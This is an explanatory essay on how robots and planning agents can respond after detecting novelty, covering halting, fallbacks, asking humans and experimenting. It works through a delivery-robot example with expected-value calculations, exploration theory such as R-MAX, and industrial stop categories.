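# What an agent should do after it detects novelty: halt, fall back, ask or experiment

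## What a novelty flag tells an agent, and the four responses

Many robots and software agents choose their actions using a model of the world, which they use to predict the result of each action. Sooner or later the world differs from the model. A door that the model lists as open is shut, a familiar action no longer has its usual result, or an object of an unknown kind stands in the way. In research on such cases, novelty means an aspect of the environment that is not in the agent's model and that the agent cannot derive from it. The same thing can therefore be novel to one agent and not to another. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues point out that a mass spectrometer may be novel to a diabetes patient but not to the doctor who works with it.

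An agent that detects novelty can stop, fall back on behaviour that its designers believe is safe, ask a human, or experiment until it has learned how the changed world works. Each response has drawbacks, and their severity depends on what has changed, which is information the agent's model lacks.

### How a mismatch raises a flag

A planning model describes the world as a set of states and the agent's actions as operators. A state is a list of facts. An operator specifies an action's preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effects, which are the facts it removes from the list and the facts it adds. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of a robot in room 1, a box in room 2 and a door between the rooms. To go through a door, the robot must be in one of the rooms that the door connects,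 and the action replaces the robot's old location with its new one. To push an object through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the object, and the action changes the location of both. The goal is to have a box in room 1. The planning program, STRIPS, works backwards from this goal. Only pushing can bring a box into room 1, pushing requires the robot to be in room 2, and going through the door gets it there. The plan therefore has two steps, going through the door and pushing the box back. STRIPS applies each operator to the list of facts in turn, so it also computes what should be true after each step.

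The robot can use these predictions to monitor its plan as it carries it out. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021), the agent performs one action, reads its sensors and checks whether the predicted facts are among the observed ones. If they are, it performs the next action. If they are not, or if the observation contains something missing from the agent's model, the agent has a novelty flag, a signal that observation and prediction disagree. Flags can also arise when the planner finds no plan for a goal that should be achievable, or when a precondition that earlier steps should have secured does not hold, as in the architecture that Goel and colleagues built. Muhammad and colleagues treat a failed prediction as clear evidence of missing knowledge when actions have fixed results. When results vary by chance, a failed prediction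 may mean only that the agent had the odds slightly wrong. A flag raised when nothing relevant has changed is called a false alarm.

Monitoring of this kind is about as old as robot planning. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, held that a robot needs it whenever its software cannot fully model its surroundings. In the same year Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, the program that supervised STRIPS plans on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, explained how a later planning system monitors plans and replans. He assumed that the monitor receives information about the world as predicates, which are statements in the planner's own vocabulary. That leaves little room for things the planner has no predicate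 for. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later made such things the subject of its SAIL-ON programme. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novel situations as those that violate explicit or implicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions, and asked for systems that act "appropriately and effectively" in them. Some teams were to build generators of novelty and others the agents, and DARPA wanted separate measures for noticing a change and for responding to it. The work began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). DARPA's programme page, *SAIL-ON*, now lists it as complete.

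### What the flag leaves open

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from one end of an office building to the other. Its model covers two kinds of floor, tile and carpet, and two routes it has driven many times, a short one along the main corridor and a longer one round the back. One morning, a few metres ahead in the main corridor, the camera picks up a dark, glossy surface where the model predicts tile. It could be water, fresh varnish, builders' plastic sheeting, a new but ordinary floor covering, or sunlight on the old tiles.

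The flag is the same in all these cases, and a run that Fikes traced for PLANEX1 shows that this is not limited to cameras. The robot has to push three boxes together using a model with three errors: it omits one box, puts another in the wrong place and lists a shut door as open. The robot sets out for box 1 and bumps into the omitted box. It backs off, photographs the obstacle, adds it to the model and tries again. This time it meets no obstacle but still doesn't end up next to box 1, because box 1 is somewhere else. The same prediction (robot next to box 1) fails both times for different reasons, and the robot needs a photograph to tell them apart.

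PLANEX repeats a failed step while the conditions for that step seem to hold. This works if the problem was temporary or if the robot has corrected its model before retrying. But in his survey *Execution Monitoring*, Fritz (2005) observes that the procedure can loop forever if the action itself is described wrongly. If the model includes an effect that the action does not have, repeating the action will never produce it. Fritz therefore separates detecting a discrepancy from diagnosing it (what happened?) and evaluating it (does the plan still work?). He thought evaluation was the neglected part. Outside toy problems, most unforeseen events don't affect what the agent is trying to do.

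The agent also cannot tell from the flag how far the change reaches. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give an example from the Monopoly simulator they built for SAIL-ON. A player may put houses on a property only after acquiring every property of its colour. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties on the board, share a colour. If only Boardwalk is recoloured, each of the two becomes its own group, so whoever buys one can build on it at once, and a good player would change strategy. If both are recoloured to the same new shade, the game goes on almost as before. A detector that reports colour changes would raise a flag in both cases.

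After a flag, the agent's model still holds predictions for all its other actions, and some of them may be wrong for the same reason as the one that failed. Muhammad and colleagues describe an agent that sees an axe for the first time, derives from its rules that the axe is a material object, and assumes that it can therefore break it and pick it up. They concede that the assumption may be wrong. The problem is worse in the corridor. If the dark patch is water, the model is wrong about driving over it, braking on it and turning on it, because all three predictions assume the same grip between wheel and floor. Reversing over the tiles that the robot has just crossed is a better bet, because the evidence for it is seconds old. The flag doesn't identify which actions depend on the broken assumption, so a person or some further reasoning has to.

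### The four responses

The baseline is to carry on unchanged, so the robot drives onto the dark patch at its normal speed. This is more reasonable than it may sound, given Fritz's point about irrelevant events, and any other response has to improve on it enough to justify its drawbacks.

An agent halts when it stops acting on the task and holds its current state or a stopped one. The delivery robot brakes on the tiles and stays there. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a similar case, in which self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds.

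A fallback is a behaviour that the designers prepared in advance, and believe is safe, for the agent to revert to. In the corridor, the robot backs away and takes the longer route. It needs to know that the patch does not affect the way back or the other route, but it does not need to know what the patch is.

Querying is asking a human for information, permission or an action before going on. The robot might send the caretaker a picture and ask what the surface is, whether it may cross, or whether someone could carry the parcel over. Only the first request would add to the robot's knowledge of the floor.

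Experimenting means acting to learn how the changed environment works. For example, the robot slowly rolls one wheel onto the edge of the patch and measures the slip. Experiments vary greatly in risk, from taking a second photograph from the tiles to crossing the whole patch with the parcel on board.

Real systems combine these responses. An agent that asks usually halts while it waits, so a slow answer also brings the drawbacks of halting. The robot in Fikes's run retreated a short distance, gathered information and then tried the original action again. Muhammad and colleagues' agent explores an unfamiliar object or, where humans or other agents are available, communicates with them. It gives up when it has no plan and nothing left to find out. Goel and colleagues' agent investigates something new for a limited time, then returns to its main task and resumes the investigation only if something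 goes wrong. The choice is therefore often about which response comes first and how long it may last.

### What a novelty means for the task

The agent would benefit from knowing whether the novelty matters for its task. Goel and colleagues define four types of novelty and illustrate them with a game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials and crafts a pogostick.

| Type | Condition | Example |
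|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | No plan that the agent can derive from its present knowledge reaches the goal. With the novelty added to that knowledge, some plan does. | The crafting table is missing, and the agent must find another way to obtain one. |
| Obstructive | The novelty causes one of the routines that carry out the agent's operators to fail. | Trees no longer break into logs unless the agent is holding a tool. |
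| Beneficial | With the novelty added, the agent can derive a plan shorter than any it had before. | A new character, the supplier, hands over a finished pogostick for nothing. |
| Nuisance | For every plan that the agent can derive with the novelty added, it already had one at least as short. | The supplier has no effect on the task. |

The types overlap more than they appear to in the table. An obstructive novelty does not harm the task if the plan doesn't use the failing action. Taken literally, the condition for a beneficial novelty also covers every prohibitive one, because an agent with no working plan has no existing plan that the new one must improve on.

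The more serious limitation for choosing a response is timing. Three of the four conditions compare what the agent can plan with and without the novelty in its knowledge. That comparison requires a description of the novelty, but at the moment of the flag the agent has only a mismatch. With the obstructive type, the agent can observe a failing action directly, but a single failure may be a slip that will not recur.

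The verdict on the supplier can change. Suppose the supplier offers a pogostick in exchange for exactly the ingredients the agent would have used to craft one. The trade saves nothing, so the agent may reasonably ignore it. If crafting then stops working, the trade becomes the way to finish the task, but an agent that never spoke to the supplier would not have the trade among its operators. An agent therefore needs some interaction with a novelty before classifying it, so it cannot first sort novelties into types and then experiment only with the ones that deserve it.

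The four types also depend only on whether the agent completes its task and how much effort that takes. Suppose the dark patch is fresh varnish and the robot can drive across it at the usual speed. The plan doesn't get longer, so the novelty counts as a nuisance at most, even though the robot ruins the floor.

### Side effects, and why the model misses some of them

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, defines a side effect as any change in the real world that executing a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The change can be good or bad. Because the definition refers to the world rather than the model, a change counts even if it is impossible according to the model. For example, wheel tracks in the varnish are a side effect even if the robot has no concept of varnish.

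A planner can miss such a change in two ways. Its model may be able to represent the change but be wrong about when it occurs, as when it includes vases but treats them as unbreakable. Or the model may be unable to represent the change at all. Klassen and colleagues use the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Their model includes facts about which squares have oil on them, so a planner can have the truck clean up a few squares. Without those facts, driving directly to the factory appears to have no consequences, and no amount of extra computation would reveal the oil.

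Saisubramanian and colleagues think it is infeasible for designers to write a complete model of an open environment, and cite two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all its indirect consequences. They give the examples of a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed, which is correct according to its model, and drenches pedestrians, and a robot vacuum cleaner that runs over animal mess and spreads it round the house. Klassen and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about models learned from data, which may have far larger vocabularies than hand-built ones and so can represent more of what might go wrong. A larger vocabulary would still not help with whatever raises a novelty flag, because that is by definition outside the model.

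How much a missed side effect matters depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. An action is irreversible if neither the earlier state nor an equally good one can be reached afterwards. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a broken vase as an example of an irreversible side effect and marks on a wall as a reversible one, though the robot may need someone else to repaint the wall. They also distinguish observing a side effect from recognising it as one. An agent may detect that it has scratched a wall without knowing that scratches are unwelcome.

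Actions taken to gather information can have side effects too. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a car that swerved left and right several times to work out its position in the lane, which can frighten the driver on a hilly, winding road. The delivery robot's test of the floor can also do damage if the floor is varnished. Rolling one wheel onto it at a crawl leaves a mark, but the slip reading is normal, so the robot crosses, leaving tracks, and delivers the parcel on time. The tracks don't raise a second flag because all the robot's predictions about its location and arrival came true.

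## When learning is worth the risk

The delivery robot has to respond to the dark patch before it knows what the patch is. A standard way to choose is to compare expected values. For each response, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the response with the highest total.

The numbers in this corridor example are invented. Delivering the parcel across the patch is worth 10, and delivering it by the longer route is worth 6 because it arrives late. Halting is worth −1. The patch is slippery with probability 0.1, and a robot that drives onto a slippery patch at normal speed falls, which subtracts 200. Asking the caretaker subtracts 2, mostly for the wait, and his answer is always correct. Testing the floor with one wheel subtracts 0.5 for the time it takes and always reveals whether the floor is slippery, but on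 a slippery floor the test makes the robot fall with probability 0.2. If the robot learns that the patch is slippery and is still upright, it takes the longer route.

| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then cross or detour | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 2 | 7.6 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |
| Test, then cross or detour | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 200) − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| Halt | −1 | −1 |
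| Carry on | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |

Carrying on ranks last, even though it works nine times out of ten. The test ranks below the detour because of falls, which happen in only two tests out of a hundred.

### The value of information

If the robot can't learn anything more, its best choice is the detour, worth 6. If it could find out for nothing whether the patch is slippery, it would cross nine times in ten and otherwise take the detour, for an average of 9.6. The difference of 3.6 is the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected result improves when it can learn something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this expected gain from the buying price, which is the most a decision maker should pay for the information. The two are equal here because the robot simply adds up gains and losses, but they can differ for an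 agent that dislikes risk.

No way of getting the information is worth more than the buying price. Asking therefore beats the detour as long as the loss from asking is less than 3.6. The same limit applies to the test, if its loss includes the damage it may do. The test loses 0.5 in time, and with probability 0.02 it turns a detour worth 6 into a fall worth −200, an expected loss of 0.02 × 206, or 4.12. The total loss of 4.62 is more than the information is worth.

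A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done anyway, so picking the best act for each possible answer can't be worse on average than picking one act for all of them. The information has value only if some answer would change the agent's choice, as Stanford's *Value-of-Information* also notes.

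*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the conclusion as a general claim and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions. One that matters a great deal for experiments is that the same acts will be available later as now, but a robot lying on its side can neither cross nor take the detour. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports the usual Bayesian reply that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning and become ordinary trade-offs once that cost is made explicit. This seems right about the fall, since the table includes both its cost and its probability. It helps less with the fresh varnish, because the robot assigns no cost to marking it and so overrates both the test and the crossing.

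### What changes the order

The ranking depends on the numbers. If the caretaker is busy and the penalty for asking is 5, the value of asking drops to 4.6, below both the test and the detour. If the robot tests more gently, so that its probability of falling on a slippery floor is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the test is worth about 8.7 and is the best option. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is better than the detour when that probability is below about 0.15, and better than asking when it is below about 0.07.

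The value of an experiment also depends on the agent's alternatives. If the longer route is closed, a robot that finds the patch slippery can only halt. The original test is then worth 4.42, which is poor compared with the old detour but far better than halting, which is worth −1. A good fallback reduces what an agent can gain from experimenting, so an agent without one may reasonably take risks that would otherwise be foolish.

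The probability that the patch is slippery has the largest effect. With every other number as in the first table, the best response changes as follows.

| Probability that the patch is slippery | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3% | Carry on |
| 0.3% to 3.6% | Test |
| 3.6% to 50% | Ask |
| Above 50% | Detour |

Learning is most worthwhile when the probability is in the middle of the range. At the low end, the answer would nearly always be that the robot may cross, and at the high end that it should go round. Somebody has to estimate this probability. Overestimating it does little harm, because the robot just asks or drives round unnecessarily, but underestimating it can do a lot of harm. If the robot puts the probability at 0.2%, it drives straight on, and if the true figure is 10%, that decision is worth −11.

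Suppose the robot has n deliveries to make instead of one, the floor stays as it is, and a fall ends all later deliveries. If the robot tests once at the start, it makes every delivery across the patch with probability 0.9, makes every delivery by the detour with probability 0.08, and falls and makes none with probability 0.02. Testing then has an expected total value of 9.48n − 4.5, against 6n for always taking the detour. The detour is better for a single delivery, but testing is better for two, at 14.46 against 12, because the robot tests only once and uses the result for both deliveries.

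A longer future makes a fall worse, because the robot also loses every delivery it would have made afterwards, so a long future doesn't justify bold experiments. Asking once yields 9.6n over n deliveries, minus the reward lost by asking. Even if asking loses 5, which makes it worse than the test for a single delivery, it yields more in total from the fifth delivery onwards. An agent that expects to run for years has more reason to learn, and also more reason to accept a larger initial loss for a way of learning that can't destroy it.

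### Optimism under uncertainty

All these calculations need a probability, and an agent that meets something of an unknown kind may have no good basis for one. A simple alternative is to assume that anything untried is good. Researchers had used this approach, called optimism under uncertainty, as a rule of thumb for years before Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified it in *R-max*.

Their algorithm, R-MAX, starts with a deliberately wrong model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state where every action gives Rmax forever. The agent computes the best plan under this model and follows it, recording the reward and next state each time it acts. Once it has taken an action in a state a set number of times, it marks that pair as known, replaces the fictitious entry with the observed reward and next-state frequencies,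 and plans again. The agent never decides explicitly whether to explore. Its plans favour untried actions because the model gives them the highest reward, and stop favouring them once the agent has enough observations to show that they are ordinary.

The proof relies on the fact that a plan that is best under the false model either earns close to the best possible average reward in the real world or has a good chance of reaching a state-action pair the agent does not yet know. The number of unknown pairs is finite, so exploration must end. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and the required accuracy.

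In the corridor, R-MAX would first need a novelty flag that resets the patch to unknown, because the algorithm doesn't reopen state-action pairs it has marked as known. After the reset, the model assigns the patch the highest possible value, so the robot drives onto it instead of taking a detour worth 6. A slow test with one wheel is also untried and gets the same value, so R-MAX has no reason to prefer it. In a world of ten states, with a best policy that needs ten steps to approach its long-run average and an allowed error of a tenth of Rmax, the formula in the proof requires 64 billion tries of each pair. A practical system could use far fewer, but the robot couldn't continue after a single fall.

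Brafman and Tennenholtz recognized this difficulty. They describe a learner that starts in a state where only one action is right and every other action leads somewhere of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the learner can't guess the right action or find out that it is good without trying the others. They therefore measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state, and they think their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other. R-MAX is a good way to learn an unknown environment if the robot can always recover from its mistakes.

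The algorithm also assumes that the agent has a complete list of its possible actions. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption and study an agent that realises it lacks some actions and can search for them with a special explore action. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) restates their result that an agent can learn to act near-optimally when its chances of finding something at each further attempt, added up over more and more attempts, grow without limit. If the chance at attempt t is 1/t, the sum grows without limit, and fast enough for learning in polynomial time. If it is 1/t², the sum levels off, and the agent may never find the action it needs. The explore action leaves the world unchanged (Halpern and colleagues compare it to thinking during a game of chess), so a fruitless search only wastes time. The model therefore covers studying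 photographs of the patch from the tiles, but not rolling a wheel onto the patch.

### Worst-case planning

The opposite policy is to assume that anything unknown is as bad as it could be, and to choose the response whose worst outcome is least bad. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a way to formalise this, in which the planner treats the environment as an opponent that chooses among the possible results, and the planner assigns no probabilities to those choices. When R-MAX plays against an opponent, it combines pessimism and optimism by planning for the worst the opponent can do while still assuming the highest reward wherever it lacks experience.

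Applied to the corridor, the rule gives the detour 6, asking 4, halting −1, carrying on −200 and the test −200.5. The robot therefore takes the detour, which is sensible on the first morning. But the rule ignores probabilities, so the robot would make the same choice if the chance of a slippery floor were one in a million, and would make it again every morning afterwards. It would not ask the caretaker either, because in the worst case the caretaker says the floor is slippery, and the robot takes the detour anyway and scores 2 less for having asked. If the patch is just a new floor covering, the robot never finds out and loses 4 on every delivery, or 1,000 over 250 working days.

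A more cautious agent does not always value information more. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Hilton's 1981 result that the value of information need not rise or fall steadily as a decision maker becomes more averse to risk. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) found a related problem for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a robot that puts the chance of a slippery floor between 1% and 30% without settling on a single number. They show that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible decision theories currently available. This is a problem because imprecise beliefs seem to reflect how little an agent knows about something new.

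Worst-case planning also depends heavily on which outcomes the designers treat as possible. If whoever changed the main corridor may have changed the back route as well, the worst case for the detour is also a fall, and halting is the only option left. But halting has a bad worst case too if someone might trip over a stationary robot in the dark. In its review of safe exploration, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a milder version of worst-case planning. The agent keeps a confidence interval for how the world responds to its actions and maximises the lowest expected reward within that interval. This restricts the agent less once data narrow the interval, but there are no such data for a new kind of floor.

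### Heaven or Hell

Optimism and worst-case planning fail in opposite ways. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show that no cleverer rule avoids both failures. An agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, with no way back. The agent cannot tell from anything it observes beforehand which action is which.

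Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, the agent runs for T steps, and its rule picks the left-hand action with probability q. The agent's expected loss is (1 − q)(T − 1) if Heaven is on the left and q(T − 1) if it is on the right. Whatever q is, at least one of these is (T − 1)/2 or more. So for every rule there is a world in which the agent's expected loss is at least half of the available reward, and running for longer does not reduce that share. In learning theory, the reward lost compared with a reference policy is called regret, and the usual aim is for the average regret per step to shrink towards zero, which an agent on its own cannot guarantee here.

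The delivery robot is slightly better off because it knows a detour, which lets it avoid ruin and guarantee 6 per delivery. It still can't guarantee a result close to the best possible, because it misses out on 4 per delivery forever if it never tries the patch and the patch is fine, and it loses everything if it tries the patch and the patch is slippery.

Plaut and colleagues group existing solutions by the assumption each one adds. Most papers assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically returns the agent to its starting point. Fewer papers assume that the agent has prior knowledge, such as a policy that is certain to be safe or a list of the actions that cause catastrophe. A few, including their own, assume that the agent can ask a mentor.

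They also point out that judging an agent only from its current state is a less obvious way of assuming that errors are recoverable. Once an agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so everything it does there is optimal by this standard. Plaut and colleagues include the step into Hell in the regret, which seems the only sensible choice if a wrecked chassis is to count against the robot.

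### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Cohen and colleagues prove that there is harm in aiming for asymptotic optimality, even though it is a forgiving standard that judges an agent only from its present position. An asymptotically optimal agent, placed in any environment that a computer could simulate, must in the long run do as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

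The theorem relies on an assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, must not approach the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive perfect rewards occasionally, even infinitely many times, but it can't receive near-perfect rewards forever. The assumption seems mild for most real tasks.

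Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent eventually destroys itself or the opportunities to do so stop recurring, which Cohen and colleagues describe as incapacitation. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the opportunities may continue but become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

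The core of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent keeps meeting a certain situation but never carries out a particular plan there more than nine times. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, then gives the maximum reward of 1 for ever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. Because the agent never makes the tenth attempt, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it keeps missing the chance to get a reward of 1 for ever, while its own expected reward stays below that. The gap does not shrink, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of attempts, and induction extends it to plans of any length, so the agent must carry out every plan infinitely often in every situation that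 keeps recurring.

Some of those plans are dangerous. If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. With infinitely many attempts, its chance of survival is zero.

Cohen and colleagues add that the best-known agents with this kind of guarantee try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. One of them uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favoring those it currently finds more credible in proportion to their credence, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The agent therefore eventually acts on every hypothesis that might be true, including the hypothesis that the patch is perfectly safe.

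The theorem is somewhat weaker than its title suggests. It gives no date for the fatal attempt, so a robot that makes only a thousand deliveries before it is scrapped might never reach it. The theorem's meaning also depends heavily on how "incapacitated" is interpreted. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world that can't reach any state of destruction must have lost much of its freedom, but they concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It wouldn't obviously suit a robot in a well-padded warehouse either. The proof seems secure, though, and the more important result is its lemma, which shows that a learner that must not miss any possible benefit cannot permanently rule out any action.

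### What prior knowledge changes

Real agents usually start with some knowledge. The delivery robot has driven through the building many times, and its designers know a good deal about floors. Both negative results concern guarantees that must hold in every possible world, so they may not fully apply to an agent that has reason to think some worlds are more likely than others.

In Heaven or Hell, prior knowledge can improve an agent's odds without guaranteeing success. An agent that has good reason to give the left-hand action a 90% chance of leading to Heaven should take it. Experience can't reduce the remaining 10% risk, because the agent chooses only once. If the agent knew for certain which actions were safe, there would be no risk, but then the situation would not be novel in the respect that matters.

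One way prior knowledge can get around the theorem of Cohen and colleagues is by excluding the strange environments on which the proof depends. If the designers know that a floor's grip does not suddenly change on the tenth attempt, a few careful tests are enough to establish how well it grips, and the robot can then stop testing.

The agent can also consider every environment and weigh each by its probability. Cohen and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some credence to every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring for good. They illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. Rewards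 lose a tenth of their weight with each step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of another try is then at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

This example has no trap, so the agent gives up only because trying reduces its reward. If it also had to weigh a possible fall, it would give up sooner. Stopping can lose reward too. If the action would have started to yield reward at step 150, the agent gets 1/2 per step for ever when it could have had 1. Cohen and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not test it, although it bothered him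 that he would never know.

The comparison of expected values at the start of this section works in the same way. It lets the robot give up on the patch, accepting that it may be permanently wrong about it, without assuming the worst about everything unknown. Its weakness is that the result depends on the prior probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for something novel. The robot can usually draw on some existing knowledge, such as its experience of similar-looking floors, but it has to judge which similarities matter. A glossy patch could be like polished tiles or like spilt water. Someone else may know what the robot doesn't, which is why Plaut and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both follow their negative results with agents that learn from a mentor.

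## Halting

The delivery robot's simplest response to the dark patch is to stop in front of it. It can do so without knowing what the patch is or having a second route, and it avoids marking the floor if the patch is varnish. The value of halting in the corridor example was −1. This value assumes that the robot is standing on dry tiles in a quiet building and that somebody will come past before long. Stopping is also an action, and its consequences depend on the machine, the place and the length of the wait.

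### How a machine stops

The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, lists an emergency stop, a protective stop and a normal stop (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025). A person who sees danger presses the emergency stop. A safety device such as a light barrier triggers the protective stop, for instance when someone walks into the robot's cell. The normal stop is for times such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, a normal stop should not unintentionally release the load, and it is also meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop. A novelty flag comes from the planning software rather than from a person or a safety device, so designers have to decide which kind of stop it triggers.

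IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The robot maker Universal Robots, in *Stop Categories*, and the equipment maker Schneider Electric both summarise them.

| Category | How the machine comes to rest | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once, and the stop is uncontrolled. | Off |
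| 1 | The controller uses the motors to bring the machine to rest. | Off as soon as the machine stands still |
| 2 | The controller uses the motors to bring the machine to rest. | On |

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to a robot manual (ManualsLib, *Glossaries*). In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. One ABB controller uses the motors to stop the machine and cuts their power after about a second, according to its manual (ManualsLib, *Protective stop and emergency stop*). All the stop categories concern power to the motors, so the cameras and computer can stay on even after a category 0 stop, and the agent can keep observing.

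The right stop category after a novelty flag depends on what the agent can still trust. A controlled stop relies on the controller and on the last stretch of a path that the robot computed with a model now in doubt. Cutting the power relies on little except brakes and friction. If the flag came from a dark patch some metres ahead of the delivery robot, the controller is probably fine, and a category 2 stop lets the robot move off again at once. If the robot notices the patch late, however, it has to brake on the patch itself. If the flag came from an arm that isn't where the model predicts, the fault may lie in the arm's own sensors, so the power should be cut. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutdowns in the event of danger, presumably because a machine with live motors can start moving again.

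Someone or something then has to end the halt. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* notes that the American standard NFPA 79, which uses the same categories, requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop. ISO 10218-1 also sets requirements for restart interlocks, which keep a stopped machine from starting until a person resets it. This works well in a factory because the person at the reset button can see whether the worker has left the cell.

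When a caretaker resets a robot after a novelty flag, the robot may compare the same floor with the same model and stop again. The halt ends for good only if the world changes back, somebody corrects the model, or the robot gets permission to ignore the mismatch. Sometimes the world changes back if the robot waits. A patch of sunlight will have moved in an hour, and a robot with its camera on will detect the change, but waiting won't resolve a mismatch caused by a new floor covering.

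### When a stopped state is safe

A halt is safe if the stopped state stays stable and harmless until somebody ends the halt, which may be much later than the designers planned. The state is stable if it doesn't turn into a worse one while the agent does nothing, given the energy the agent has left. It is harmless if the machine, where it stands, doesn't cause injury or damage or put anyone in danger.

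A stationary robot arm in a factory cell comes closest to meeting this condition, because it is bolted to the floor, brakes hold its joints, and it can stay there for days. How it is stopped still matters. OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, warns that an arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line leaks and the pressure falls, and it considers electric robots safer to power down. A machine may also coast after a power cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep people out of the area until it stops.

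Cutting the power can be dangerous if the arm is holding a load. A vacuum gripper or an electromagnet lets go when it loses power, so a stop that removes all power drops the load on whatever is underneath. Keeping the power on avoids this but makes the halt depend on the supply. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, stopping it keeps the hand trapped and continues the harm. The current ISO standard has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which a rescuer would need to do in this case.

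The robot standards also rely on the surroundings. ISO 10218-1, as previewed in *Robotics* (2025) from the Slovak standards office ÚNMS SR, deals with workplaces that exclude the public. It does not cover service robots or the mobility of robots on moving platforms, so the office delivery robot is outside its scope. Stopped in the corridor, that robot is stable but may be in the way. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires users to make sure that robots don't stop in front of emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers. A robot that brakes wherever it is when it detects novelty could stop in front of one of these.

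A car stopped in traffic is also stable, since its brakes will hold it, but it may not be harmless, because the drivers behind it don't expect a stationary car in a moving lane. Stopping at the edge of the road reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the American truck regulator recently granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks show warning beacons when stopped on a highway shoulder.

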